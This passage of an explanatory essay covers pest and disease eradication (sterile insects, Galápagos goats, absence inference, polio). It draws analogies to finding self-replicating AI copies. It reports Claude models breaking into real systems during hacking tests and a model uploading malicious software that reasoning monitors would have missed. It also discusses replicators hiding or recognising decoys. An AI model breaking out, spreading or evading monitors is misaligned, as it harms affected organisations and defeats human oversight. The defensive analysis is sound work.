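One explanation is that the factory flies had become poor mates. A factory population breeds for many generations in crowded artificial conditions, and the flies that do best there may not do best outdoors. *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* attributes the programme's declining results in the 1970s to this process, and says that replacing the factory stock with wild flies restored the earlier results.

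Gutierrez and colleagues give more weight to the weather. The winter before the outbreak was mild, and monsoon winds had probably carried females north from Mexico. They also cite field evidence that the way aircraft distributed the flies was a bigger problem than the males' ability to compete. The decline in screwworms after the switch to the new stock does not show which explanation is right, because the cold winters from 1976 to 1980 would have reduced their numbers anyway.

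The releases were very inefficient. In a simulation of Tuxtla Gutiérrez in southern Mexico, 23 sterile flies per square kilometre every two weeks were enough for eradication if they mated as well as wild flies and landed in the right places. The programme released about 34 times as many. After adjusting for mating rates in the field, Gutierrez and colleagues estimate an average efficacy of 1.7%, though they acknowledge that this estimate is rough.

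Their statistical analysis of the outbreaks found that cold and rainfall in the previous year predicted the number of cases, while the number of sterile flies released did not. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because officials used reported cases to direct the releases, which could hide an effect. One critic, Readshaw, called the eradication a "grand delusion" and wrongly predicted that it would end when the weather improved. Conditions favoured outbreaks in several later years, including 2007 and 2010, but none occurred. Cold also could not explain the fly's disappearance from tropical Mexico, so the releases must have caused much of the decline there.

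### Melon flies in Okinawa

Melon flies infest cucumbers, melons and other crops, so Japan banned farmers in Okinawa, where the flies were present, from shipping untreated produce out of the islands. The flies were much more densely concentrated than screwworms. *Eradication of the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae Coquillett, by Mass Release* (Kakinohana, Kuba and colleagues, 1997) reports an estimated peak of 34.4 million wild males on the Miyako Islands, or about 150,000 per square kilometre. The factory could produce 30 million flies a week.

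The project therefore began by killing males. Helicopters scattered cotton strings soaked in insecticide and a scent that attracts male melon flies, which reduced their numbers to less than a twentieth. Sterile releases followed in August 1984, but traps caught few sterile flies for the first seven months, partly because of the season. Staff had also been sifting pupae out of the bedding after three days, which may have left the adults unable to fly well. Waiting five or six days improved their flight.

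Wild flies also persisted in "hot spots" where farmers grew vegetables. Spreading sterile flies evenly left too few there, so the staff used the ratio of sterile to wild flies in each trap to decide where to release millions more. Traps caught no wild flies after February 1987. The project cleared the last islands in 1993, after releasing almost 53 billion sterile flies on the three main island groups.

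An earlier trial on Kume Island shows the accelerating effect. When staff released a million sterile flies a week, the traps never caught more sterile flies than wild ones. Staff doubled the releases and then doubled them again, and the ratio of sterile to wild flies rose to 10 and then to more than 100. Quadrupling the releases could not alone raise the ratio a hundredfold, so most of the change must have come from the disappearance of wild flies.

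Koyama and Tanaka (1984) report that melon flies had reappeared on Kume four times by 1982, despite continuing releases of sterile flies, and that staff eliminated them each time by releasing more. Okinawa was still releasing sterile flies in 2022 to guard against reinvasion, according to *Suppression of cue-lure attraction in male Bactrocera cucurbitae (Coquillett)* (Sasaki, Kaneda and Oikawa, 2022).

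### Females that avoid sterile males

New factory stock can correct a decline in the sterile males, but it may not help if wild females evolve to avoid them. Researchers have seldom reported such avoidance evolving, and *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* offers an explanation based on a mathematical model.

In one simulation, managers maintained three million sterile males against a population with 330,000 females. A few females had a fourfold preference for wild males. These females left more offspring than the others, so their share of the population rose, but fertile males became so scarce that even the females who preferred them mostly mated with sterile males. When fewer than 1% of females had the preference at the start, the population died out. At 3% it recovered, although 5% more sterile males would have prevented the recovery.

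The protection depends on continuing the releases. In the same model, avoidance spread when managers repeatedly stopped just before eradication and started again after the population had recovered. Keeping a constant ratio of sterile to wild males also let the population survive, because fertile males never became scarce enough.

### Decoy machines

The sterile insect technique works because female insects need mates to reproduce. Self-replicating AI copies itself without mating, so defenders have no equivalent of a sterile male to release.

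Defenders could instead set up decoys, computers that look vulnerable but cannot run a copy. The comparison with sterile males here rests on inference, not experiment. If a replicator chooses at random among *V* vulnerable machines and *D* decoys, a share *V*/(*V* + *D*) of its attempts reaches a real target. This expression resembles Knipling's but does not include the number of copies. With 10,000 vulnerable machines and 20,000 decoys, two-thirds of attempts fail whether there are ten copies or a thousand. That would usefully cut an R of 2.2 to about 0.7, but unlike sterile males, the decoys would not become more effective as the replicator became rarer.

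Decoys would become more effective as vulnerable machines became rarer. If owners repaired all but 1,000 of the machines, the same decoys would absorb 95% of attempts. But a replicator that learned to recognise decoys would benefit at once, because it would need only another vulnerable machine, whereas a fly that avoids sterile males still needs a fertile one.

Fake collaborators would be a closer match to sterile males. If agents had to find one another in order to replicate, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, defenders could introduce *S* impostors among *N* real agents. The chance that a contact was real would be *N*/(*N* + *S*), which would fall as real agents disappeared. The agents might defeat this by using a shared secret key to identify one another.

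## Finding the last individuals and proving that none are left

Sterile flies find the last wild females on their own, but in most campaigns people have to search, and each capture costs more as the animals become rare. When searchers stop finding any, managers must judge whether the population is gone or just too small to find.

### How the cost of a capture rises

Suppose that on any day a hunter has the same small chance, *a*, of finding and shooting each remaining goat. The expected catch is then

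captures = a × effort × N

where effort is the number of hunter-days and *N* is the number of goats left. If *a* is 0.001, a hunter shoots ten goats a day when there are 10,000 and one a day when there are 1,000. The population falls by a constant percentage per hunter-day, so every tenfold reduction takes the same effort, about 2.3/*a* hunter-days.

The table assumes that *a* is 0.001, a hunter-day costs $100 and the goats do not breed. That value of *a* matches Raoul Island, where the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days.

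| Population | Goats removed | Hunter-days | Cost per goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100 | 900 | 2,300 | $256 |
| 100 to 10 | 90 | 2,300 | $2,560 |
| 10 to 1 | 9 | 2,300 | $25,600 |

The last goat takes another 1,000 hunter-days on average, which costs $100,000. Hunters who have removed 99% of the goats have therefore done only about 60% of the work.

If breeding would otherwise increase the herd by 75% a year, just keeping its size constant takes about 560 hunter-days a year, whether it has 1,000 goats or ten.

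### Goats in the Galápagos

The largest test of this arithmetic was a campaign against feral goats that were destroying native vegetation in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands. The national park and the Charles Darwin Foundation ran the campaign, called Project Isabela, first on Santiago, an island of 585 km², and then on the northern part of Isabela, the archipelago's largest island. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) gives the results for each method, including the use of Judas goats, which are collared animals that lead hunters to other goats.

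| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by hunters on the ground | 66,213 | 2,637 |
| Killed from helicopters | 12,192 | 55,657 |
| Killed with the help of Judas goats | 1,174 | 4,524 |
| Total | 79,579 | 62,818 |
| Cost per goat | $81 | $65 |
| Cost per hectare | $110 | $9 |

The Isabela campaign cost much less per hectare than the one on Santiago, partly because of helicopters and partly because the staff had already learned their skills on Santiago. But the comparison overstates Isabela's advantage, because the campaign left some goats alive in the south of the island. Removing 50 of them later, along with 125 donkeys, cost $318,000.

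Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009), in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*, put the cost of the Santiago campaign at about $6.1 million. Removing the last 1,000 goats accounted for $2.0 million of that, or $2,000 each, compared with about $52 each for the rest. The very last goats cost more than $10,000 each to remove.

The cost rose steeply, but less than the simple model predicts. If the first 78,600 goats cost $4.1 million to remove, a constant *a* implies about $7 million for the last 1,000. Modern Farmer's *Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos* (2013) quotes the scientist Linda Cayot as saying that the last 5% took as much effort as the first 95%. The model implies that the last 5% would take about three times as much.

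Part of the difference probably comes from the early hunting. Some hunters shot more than 80 goats in a day, so the time needed to shoot goats, rather than to find them, may have limited the catch. The teams also changed their methods as goats became rare, which would have raised *a*.

### Why the survivors are harder to catch

Treating *a* as constant means assuming that all goats are equally easy to find. If they differ, hunters remove the easy ones first. Suppose 900 goats have an *a* of 0.001 and 100 warier ones have an *a* of 0.0001. After 4,600 hunter-days, nine of the ordinary goats and 63 of the wary ones remain. The wary goats have gone from 10% of the population to almost 90%, and about 72 goats survive instead of the ten that the simple model predicts.

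Animals also learn to avoid hunters. Carrion and colleagues report that goats soon became wary of the helicopters and hid in bushes, caves and lava tunnels, so crews had to drop off shooters to hunt them on foot. A goat that escapes may be harder to find next time, so the crews made preventing escapes their priority. Hughes (2012), in *Galápagos Monday*, quotes the Santiago team's rule that hunters should treat every goat as if it were the last on the island.

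A smaller campaign described by Seychelles Nation killed 202 goats in four months and then only 25 more in the rest of its five years. Six of the 25 were the campaign's own Judas goats. *Feral goat eradications on islands* lists not finding the last survivors as a common reason campaigns fail. Low numbers alone can make the search hard. A single rat that had swum to the New Zealand island of Otata evaded scientists for weeks.

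### Judas goats

To make a Judas goat, staff capture a goat, sterilise it, fit it with a radio collar and release it. Goats are social, so the Judas goat seeks out others. Hunters follow the radio signal, shoot its companions and leave the Judas goat alive to find more. It can find goats that may be almost invisible from a helicopter, such as those hidden in lava tunnels.

On Isabela, staff deployed more than 700 Judas goats two or three kilometres apart. Over 465 days, helicopter crews checked the Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 3,439 goats found with them, plus 1,085 others they came across during the same operations. When Judas goats found one another, staff moved them to empty areas.

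After hunting had removed 98.5% of the goats on Santiago, 213 Judas goats led hunters to the rest. Some were "Mata Hari" goats, sterilised females with hormone implants that kept them in heat for long periods. They attracted males at a higher rate, and Cruz and colleagues think these females probably made the campaign shorter and cheaper.

Judas goats also provide evidence that a population is gone. If they meet only one another for months, there are probably no wild goats nearby. A year after the last kill on Santiago, hunters and dogs searched the whole island again and found only Judas goats. The team spent $467,064 on monitoring to confirm the result. Staff left 266 Judas goats on Isabela for future monitoring.

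A goat found after an island has been cleared may have been brought there by people rather than missed by hunters. People returned goats to cleared Galápagos islands at least nine times between 2000 and 2011, sometimes for food and sometimes to pressure the park over fishing permits. Staff collected DNA samples so they could later tell whether a goat was descended from survivors or came from another island.

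### Inferring absence from searches that find nothing

A search that finds nothing is more likely if the population is gone, but it can also happen if the searchers have missed someone. Let *q* be the probability, before the searches begin, that the population is gone. Let *s* be the detection probability, meaning the chance that one search finds a target that is present. If all *n* searches find nothing, either the population is gone, which has probability *q*, or it is present and every search missed it, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)^*n*. The probability that it is gone is therefore

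P(absent after n clear searches) = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − s)^n)

The table shows how many clear searches it takes to reach 95%.

| Detection probability | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 28 | 15 |

The starting value *q* depends on the removal work. Managers who have baited every part of an island can reasonably start with a higher *q* than managers who know their bait lines had gaps. If both groups then run identical searches and find nothing, the first group will be more confident that no animals are left.

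The formula can also be used to estimate how much search effort is needed. Under the hunting model, the chance of missing a lone goat is e^(−*a* × effort). With an *a* of 0.001 and a *q* of 0.5, reaching 95% confidence that no goats remain takes about 2,900 hunter-days without a sighting. Proving that the last goat is gone would take almost three times as much work as finding it.

### Pigs on Santa Cruz and cats on San Nicolas

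To use the formula, managers need an estimate of *s*, which they can get from the removal campaign. If 100 hunter-days yield 50 pigs and the next 100 yield 25, hunters are apparently removing half of the remaining pigs each time. That implies there were about 100 pigs at the start and about 25 are left, and another 100 hunter-days should have about a 50% chance of finding any particular pig.

Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison developed a statistical version of this calculation for the feral pigs of Santa Cruz Island, California, in *Quantifying eradication success* (2009). Hunters killed 5,036 pigs in a $5 million campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*, and monitoring continued after the last confirmed death in 2006. The researchers used the hunting records to estimate, for each hunting method, how the chance of detecting a pig rose with effort. They then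 calculated how much monitoring without finding a pig would justify declaring success.

*Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* (Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to cats on another Californian island. Between June 2009 and April 2010, a conservation group removed 57 cats, mostly with traps. The model gave a 95% chance that between one and four remained. Staff then removed two more. After that, they searched 270 km for tracks and other signs and ran cameras for 3,294 camera-nights without detecting another cat.

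This prediction was successful, but a single case cannot show that the method is reliable. The researchers warn that their estimates of *s* may be wrong if cats become harder to detect during a campaign. Staff stopped searching for tracks before the removal work ended, which may have made that method seem more effective than it was. They used dogs while cats were still common, and the scent of many cats and more than 500 island foxes may have confused the dogs.

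Ramsey and colleagues recommend using every detection method until the last animals are gone. They also suggest releasing marked, sterilised cats to see how many the cameras detect, which would measure *s* directly.

### When to stop looking

Each search that finds nothing raises the probability that none are left, but that probability never reaches 100%. Managers often choose a threshold of 95% or 99% without accounting for the cost of another search or the damage a missed survivor could do.

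Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, instead propose stopping when the expected costs of further searching outweigh the expected benefits. They developed the rule for weeds, whose seeds can survive in the soil after every visible plant is gone. The expected cost of stopping after *n* clear surveys is roughly

n × cost of a survey + P(still present) × cost of stopping too early

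Suppose *q* is 0.5, *s* is 0.3, each survey costs $10,000 and a false declaration of success would cost $1.4 million.

| Clear surveys | Chance that the target is still present | Surveys plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | $251,000 |
| 9 | 3.9% | $144,000 |
| 11 | 1.9% | $137,000 |
| 15 | 0.5% | $157,000 |

The best time to stop is after 11 surveys, two more than the 95% threshold requires. If each survey cost only $1,000, the best time would be after 17. If surveys stayed at the original price but falsely declaring eradication would cost $100 million, it would be after 23. A roughly seventyfold increase in possible damage only about doubles the number of surveys, because each survey that finds nothing cuts the remaining risk by about 30%.

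Regan and colleagues applied their rule to the eradication of the weed *Helenium amarum* and found that the programme had stopped later than necessary. The managers on San Nicolas were also cautious. They estimated that falsely declaring eradication would cost $1.4 million, the price of repeating the whole project. The table shows the effort each rule required if managers used only one of the two methods.

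| Stopping rule | Searches for signs of cats | Camera-nights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that a cat remains | 45 km | 277 |
| 1% chance that a cat remains | 55 km | 427 |
| Lowest expected cost | 75 km | 1,196 |
| Effort actually made | 270 km | 3,294 |

The lowest-cost rule required much more camera use because a camera-night cost only $1.70. Extra monitoring was cheap compared with repeating the project, so continuing well past the best stopping point wasted little money.

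Managers often cannot estimate *s* well enough to use these rules. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* therefore proposes inferring presence from the pattern of past sightings. If sightings occur at a constant rate, the chance that *k* sightings all fall in the first half of a period is (1/2)^*k*. Ten sightings in one year followed by none in the next would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. But sightings become less frequent as a population shrinks, so a long gap may mean that a few animals remain rather than none.

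### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's review of its own security incidents in 2026 raised these questions in software. The company had to find a few serious events in an enormous number of records and judge whether it had missed any. In tests of hacking ability, its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems because a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Each break-in involved a single model working alone, so none was a case of an AI replicator spreading.

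Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August it found that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

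Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of detection, much like releasing marked cats, but four is a small sample. If the search has a probability *s* of finding each incident, it will find all four with probability *s*^4, which is 66% if *s* is 0.9, 24% if *s* is 0.7 and 6% if *s* is 0.5. The search is therefore unlikely to miss more than about half of similar incidents, but it could easily miss three in ten. To rule out an *s* below 0.95 with similar confidence, Anthropic would need to find 59 out of 59 known incidents. It could plant realistic test cases to reach that number.

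The four incidents were also not a random sample. An earlier scan had found three of them, so they may have been easier to recognise than any that remain. That scan missed the fourth because Anthropic had not included its transcripts. Finding it again showed that the wider search had filled this gap, but gave little evidence of how well the search would recognise a subtler case.

Such a search succeeds only if the collection includes the relevant transcript, the first scan flags it, and the reviewer recognises what happened. If each of these three steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, *s* is about 86%.

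False alarms are another problem when the target is rare. If a reviewer wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, people would have to check 920 false alarms. Setting the reviewer to report fewer cases would reduce that work but could lower *s*.

### When the formula gives too much confidence

The absence formula assumes that every search has the same chance of success and that searches fail independently. Suppose managers estimated *s* at 0.3 when animals were common, but it fell to 0.1 for the survivors. After nine searches that found nothing, they would put the probability that the target was gone at 96%, when it should be 72%.

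Repeating a search helps even less if the search cannot detect some targets at all. Let *h* be the probability that a surviving population is undetectable. The probability of missing it in all *n* searches is then *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)^*n*, which never falls below *h*. The table assumes *q* = 0.5 and, for targets that the search can detect, *s* = 0.3.

| Clear searches | h = 0 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 |
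|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96% | 92% | 81% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 95% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 95% | 83% |

Adding a different method can help where repeating the same one does not. If two methods each miss a fifth of possible survivors, but for unrelated reasons, both miss only 4%, and the ceiling on confidence that none are left rises from 83% to 96%. Similarly, health workers looking for polio test sewage as well as examining patients, because most infected people have no symptoms.

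Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts could create a shared blind spot. Anthropic found evidence of this problem in a separate test of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The large review did find that incident. But if one AI reviewer can accept another model's mistaken account, similar reviewers might accept it too, and their agreement would add little evidence.

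Anthropic says that Claude did not try to hide evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. An AI replicator might hide, so defenders could not assume that they would find it as easily. They would also have no complete set of transcripts to search, because copies could run on computers whose owners keep none.

Small doubts about individual networks can also add up to a large doubt about the whole internet. If 100 companies are each 99% sure that their own networks are clean, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are clean is only about 37%.

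Waiting can help defenders find active copies. Surviving rats breed and become easier to find, which is one reason conservationists often wait two years before declaring an island clear. Active copies that kept spreading would likewise give defenders more chances to notice them. Stored copies are more like dormant seeds in the soil, because they produce no activity to detect. A search for unusual network traffic has an *s* of zero for a stored copy, so even thousands of clear searches would not change the probability that no stored copies remain.

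Defenders could also find active copies the way hunters use a Judas goat to find other goats, by watching a captured copy and tracing any others that contact it. This would work only if the copies communicated. Goats seek company even when hunters are using it to find them, but a replicator that can spread alone has no need to contact the others.

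## Hidden infection and the unfinished eradication of polio

Most people infected with poliovirus show no symptoms, which makes infections harder to find than goats or cats, which leave tracks. The virus multiplies in the gut, spreads mainly through faeces, and only occasionally invades the nervous system and causes paralysis. Smallpox searchers could look for a rash, but polio workers who look for paralysis find only a tiny fraction of infections. This helps explain why the polio campaign is more than 25 years behind schedule.

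The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. Wild poliovirus, the natural virus rather than the strains in vaccines, was then endemic in more than 125 countries, according to *Surveillance of acute flaccid paralysis in the Marches region (Italy)*. WHO estimates that polio paralysed about 350,000 people in 1988. In 2025 the world recorded 52 wild cases.

### One case for hundreds of infections

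The three types of poliovirus differ in how often they cause paralysis. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, give one paralytic case per 200 infections for type 1 and one per 2,000 for type 2. Estimates for type 3 are around one per 1,000.

If a fraction *c* of infections cause paralysis, the chance that *n* infections cause none is (1 − *c*)^*n*. The table uses this formula to show how many people a virus can infect before a paralysed child is likely to reveal it.

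| Type | Infections per paralysed person | Infections for a 95% chance of at least one case | Wild virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | about 600 | Still spreading |
| 2 | 2,000 | about 6,000 | Last seen in 1999, declared eradicated in 2015 |
| 3 | about 1,000 | about 3,000 | Last seen in 2012, declared eradicated in 2019 |

At the type 1 ratio of infections to paralytic cases, the 52 cases in 2025 correspond to about 10,000 infections. The true number was probably higher, because vaccinated people can still carry the virus but are much less likely to be paralysed.

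### Looking for paralysis and testing sewage

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the Gates Foundation, relies on two kinds of surveillance. In the first, health workers report every child whose limbs suddenly go limp, whatever the suspected cause, and laboratories test the child's stool for poliovirus. This misses every infection without paralysis, as well as paralysed children whom no health worker sees. Samples can also be delayed in transit, and GPEI (2025) reports that shipments from northern Yemen were blocked for nine months, so cases there were detected late.

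The second method is to test sewage. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they are ill, so one sample can reveal an infection among thousands of people. A WHO assessment in August 2026 counted 57 positive sewage samples in Pakistan that year but only one paralysed child, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

Sewage testing covers only the places where staff take samples. A positive result does not identify who is infected, and a single positive may come from a traveller. The number of positives also depends on how many samples staff collect. Pakistan and Afghanistan expanded their testing in September 2023, and GPEI attributes part of the later rise in detections to that expansion.

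*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* estimates that in Nigeria between 2014 and 2016, even the two systems together had only a 5% to 9% chance of detecting infection in any given month. If we start from even odds that the virus is gone, the absence formula from the previous section gives 32 to 58 months without a detection before we could be 95% sure. This figure is rough because it ignores the possibility that an outbreak grows and becomes easier to find.

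### How long the silence must last

Eichner and Dietz (1996) simulated how long polio could spread undetected. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* describes modelling that supported a three-year waiting period, because three years without a case gave 95% confidence that transmission had stopped, provided that surveillance caught every paralysed child. Kew, Cochi and colleagues (2014) explain in *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* that three years became the minimum for certifying a region. GPEI's current plan refers to a flexible period of at least two years.

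Nigeria showed why that proviso matters. According to *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, the country's last case then known was in July 2014. In two earlier models of northern Nigeria, one year without a case was enough, while in more general models it took three years or more. In September 2015 WHO announced that Nigeria had interrupted transmission.

The following year, polio paralysed children in the north-eastern state of Borno, where the insurgency by the Islamist group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of many areas. WHO said the virus most closely matched a strain last detected in Borno in 2011, so it had probably spread unseen for about five years. The virus had survived in areas that health workers could not reach, though the models may have been accurate for the rest.

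### How a vaccine becomes a new target

There are two types of polio vaccine. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and protects against paralysis, but does little to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut and spreading. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus and produces immunity in the gut, which is why *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication* calls it necessary for eradication. Grassly (2013), in *The final stages of the global eradication of poliomyelitis*, points out that the oral vaccine works less well in poorer countries, so children there need repeated doses.

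The weakened virus can itself start an outbreak:

1. A vaccinated child sheds the vaccine virus, and other people catch it. If most of them are immune, it soon dies out.
2. If many are not immune, it keeps passing from person to person and accumulates mutations.
3. Some of these undo the changes that made the virus safe. It can then spread and paralyse as readily as wild virus.
4. Health workers respond with more live vaccine of the same type. If they miss too many children, the new vaccine virus can spread among them and start another outbreak.

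Molodecky and Sutter found that this cycle had repeated many times in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Over eight years, it detected 26 separate vaccine-derived strains of type 2, and 22 of them came from vaccine used inside the country.

Laboratories can estimate how long a strain has been spreading by counting the changes in one stretch of its genome, which is about 900 letters long and changes by roughly 1% a year. A strain with 27 changes has therefore been spreading for about three years, even if it was first detected last week.

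### Withdrawing the type 2 vaccine

By 2015 wild type 2 poliovirus was gone, but the oral vaccine still contained a weakened version of it. That component caused over 90% of vaccine-derived outbreak cases, according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*. It also directly paralysed about 200 people a year worldwide, among vaccinated children and their contacts. The vaccine was now the only source of type 2 polio, so GPEI decided to remove the type 2 component.

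Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. They were also supposed to give children at least one dose of the injected vaccine, which covers all three types, but supplies ran short.

Researchers analysed stool and sewage from 112 countries over the first 15 months and found that type 2 virus was disappearing rapidly. GPEI announced the result under the title *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. But every child born after the withdrawal lacked gut immunity to type 2, and the virus was still spreading undetected in several countries. Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth.

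GPEI commissioned Molodecky and Sutter to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that "the switch was a failure". Over eight years, vaccine-derived type 2 had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries in the six years or so before the withdrawal. Responding to the outbreaks had cost more than $1.8 billion.

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame vaccination campaigns that came too late, covered too small an area or missed too many children. Some officials had delayed campaigns while they waited for a safer vaccine. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their first outbreaks with large campaigns, while Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread to their neighbours. This comparison supports Molodecky and Sutter's explanation, although Pakistan had the advantage of a large workforce already fighting wild polio.

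GPEI acknowledged shortcomings, but said the decision was based on the best evidence available and that immunity had proved lower than estimated. It also said that cases had fallen by about 60% between 2020 and 2023 and were continuing to decline in 2024. But the total rose from 395 cases in 2023 to 448 in 2024, which GPEI later attributed to the backlog of samples from Yemen.

The safer vaccine, nOPV2, has been in use since 2021. Its weakened virus is less likely to regain the ability to paralyse, but Molodecky and Sutter report that new strains have continued to emerge despite the vaccine's wide use. GPEI still has to withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 after it eradicates wild polio. The evaluators recommend that GPEI first prove it can end outbreaks within six months after they become persistent. A second failure could be worse, since type 1 paralyses ten times as often as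 type 2.

### Polio in late 2026

Wild polio remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The table combines GPEI's figures with counts from VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) and Arab News' *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan’s anti-polio campaign* (2026). The 2026 figures run to late October for Afghanistan and to November for Pakistan.

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Total wild cases |
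|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 so far | 42 | 9 | 51 |

The number of polio cases can change quickly. In July, when Afghanistan had reported seven cases and Pakistan three, WHO officials spoke of a "historic opportunity" in Pakistan, according to Gulf News' *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan* (2026). Three months later, Afghanistan's count had risen to 42.

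Afghan officials blame refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). That may be partly right, but cases were falling in Pakistan at the time. VOA points instead to the Taliban's September 2024 ban on house-to-house vaccination, which forces families to bring their children to mosques and other sites. The ban cannot be the whole explanation either, since Afghan cases fell slightly in 2025. In Pakistan, insecurity keeps vaccinators from reaching about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, on the Afghan border.

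Vaccine-derived polio affects many more countries. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) reports that WHO is most concerned about the Lake Chad Basin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where some vaccination rounds have no funding. Independent assessors confirmed in 2026 that type 2 outbreaks had ended in five other African countries. In March, a London sewage sample contained vaccine-derived type 2 virus, the tenth time poliovirus had been detected in British sewage since 2024, according to *Charity calls for government funding action as poliovirus detected again* (UK Fundraising, 2026).

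Donors have spent roughly $20 billion on the initiative since 1988. Its budget for 2026 is $786 million, about 30% less than planned. From 2025 to 2026, GPEI cut its budget for Afghanistan and Pakistan by 18%, for outbreak response by 26%, and for surveillance in other countries by 34%. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) attributes the shortfall largely to reductions in foreign aid by the United States and other wealthy countries, and reports a $1.7 billion funding gap up to 2029. In March 2026, Britain announced that it would stop funding GPEI.

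The latest deadline for stopping wild polio, June 2026, has also passed. Pakistan now aims to stop it by the end of 2027. GPEI had hoped to certify eradication in 2028, but that depended on both Pakistan and Afghanistan meeting the June deadline. It aims to end all type 2 transmission by the end of 2028.

### Whether to persist

Some specialists have long doubted that the campaign can finish. In 2006 Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner argued in *Science* that the world should aim for effective control of polio instead of eradication. Arita had led the smallpox campaign in its final years, and Fenner was lead author on its official history.

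The failed withdrawal and the missed deadlines have since strengthened their case. The main remaining obstacles are war, mistrust and government policy, which more vaccine cannot remove. The money might also save more lives elsewhere. The 2026 budget comes to about $15 million for each wild case recorded so far, though that measure is unfair because the spending also prevents cases and fights vaccine-derived outbreaks.

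Supporters of eradication reply that polio cases would rise if the effort weakened. In *The fight against polio is almost won*, the British MP Cooper cites a warning that polio could again paralyse up to 200,000 children a year. Rotary expects eradication to save $33 billion in health costs by 2100. In *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, Memish and Ahmed (2026) argue that the remaining problems are specific and have known solutions, such as visiting every home.

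The forecast of 200,000 cases is a strong argument against abandoning vaccination, but a weaker one against well-funded control. Such control could still be expensive, because holding polio at a few hundred cases a year would require many of the same campaigns indefinitely. The projected savings depend on eradication succeeding, and much of the benefit comes only when countries can safely stop using the oral vaccine, which GPEI has not yet achieved even for type 2.

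Eradication and control would require much the same work in Afghanistan and Pakistan for years. They differ more in spending on surveillance and outbreak response in other countries, where budget cuts are already moving the campaign towards control.

### Hidden copies and spreading remedies

Counting the visible harm from AI replicators could badly understate how many there are. If one active copy in 200 causes a reported incident, ten reports imply 2,000 copies. If that ratio fell to one in 2,000, ten reports would imply 20,000. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, and it could change much faster than polio's because a capable agent might deliberately avoid attention.

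Defenders would therefore need a way to find copies that have done no noticeable harm, as sewage testing finds polio infections that cause no paralysis. Internet providers could, for example, sample network traffic for signs of copying. Defenders would also need to distinguish preventing harm from stopping the spread. Blocking a replicator's fraud attempts would protect its targets, but the copies could keep spreading, much as the injected vaccine prevents paralysis without reliably stopping transmission.

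Polio also shows that a remedy that spreads by itself can become part of the problem. Defenders might release a program that copies itself from machine to machine and removes the replicator, as people have tried against computer worms. Ordinary software copies itself exactly, so it would not mutate back into a dangerous form as a vaccine virus can. The risk would be greater if the remedy were an AI agent that could rewrite its own instructions, or if an attacker could capture and alter it. Before releasing the remedy, defenders would need a tested way to remove it.

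## Reinvasion, and resurgence after surveillance is relaxed

A population can return to a cleared area through reinvasion, when new individuals arrive from outside, or through resurgence, when a few survivors multiply after people stop suppressing them or looking for them. Managers need to know which has happened, because more thorough removal does not prevent reinvasion and stricter border checks do not prevent resurgence.

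### How long a cleared area stays clear

Many arrivals come to nothing. A lone male rat cannot found a population, and wardens catch others before they breed. If individuals arrive at random and independently of one another, the average wait until one of them succeeds is

mean time to re-establishment = 1/(arrivals per year × chance that an arrival establishes)

and the chance that the area is still clear after *t* years is e^(−*t*/mean time).

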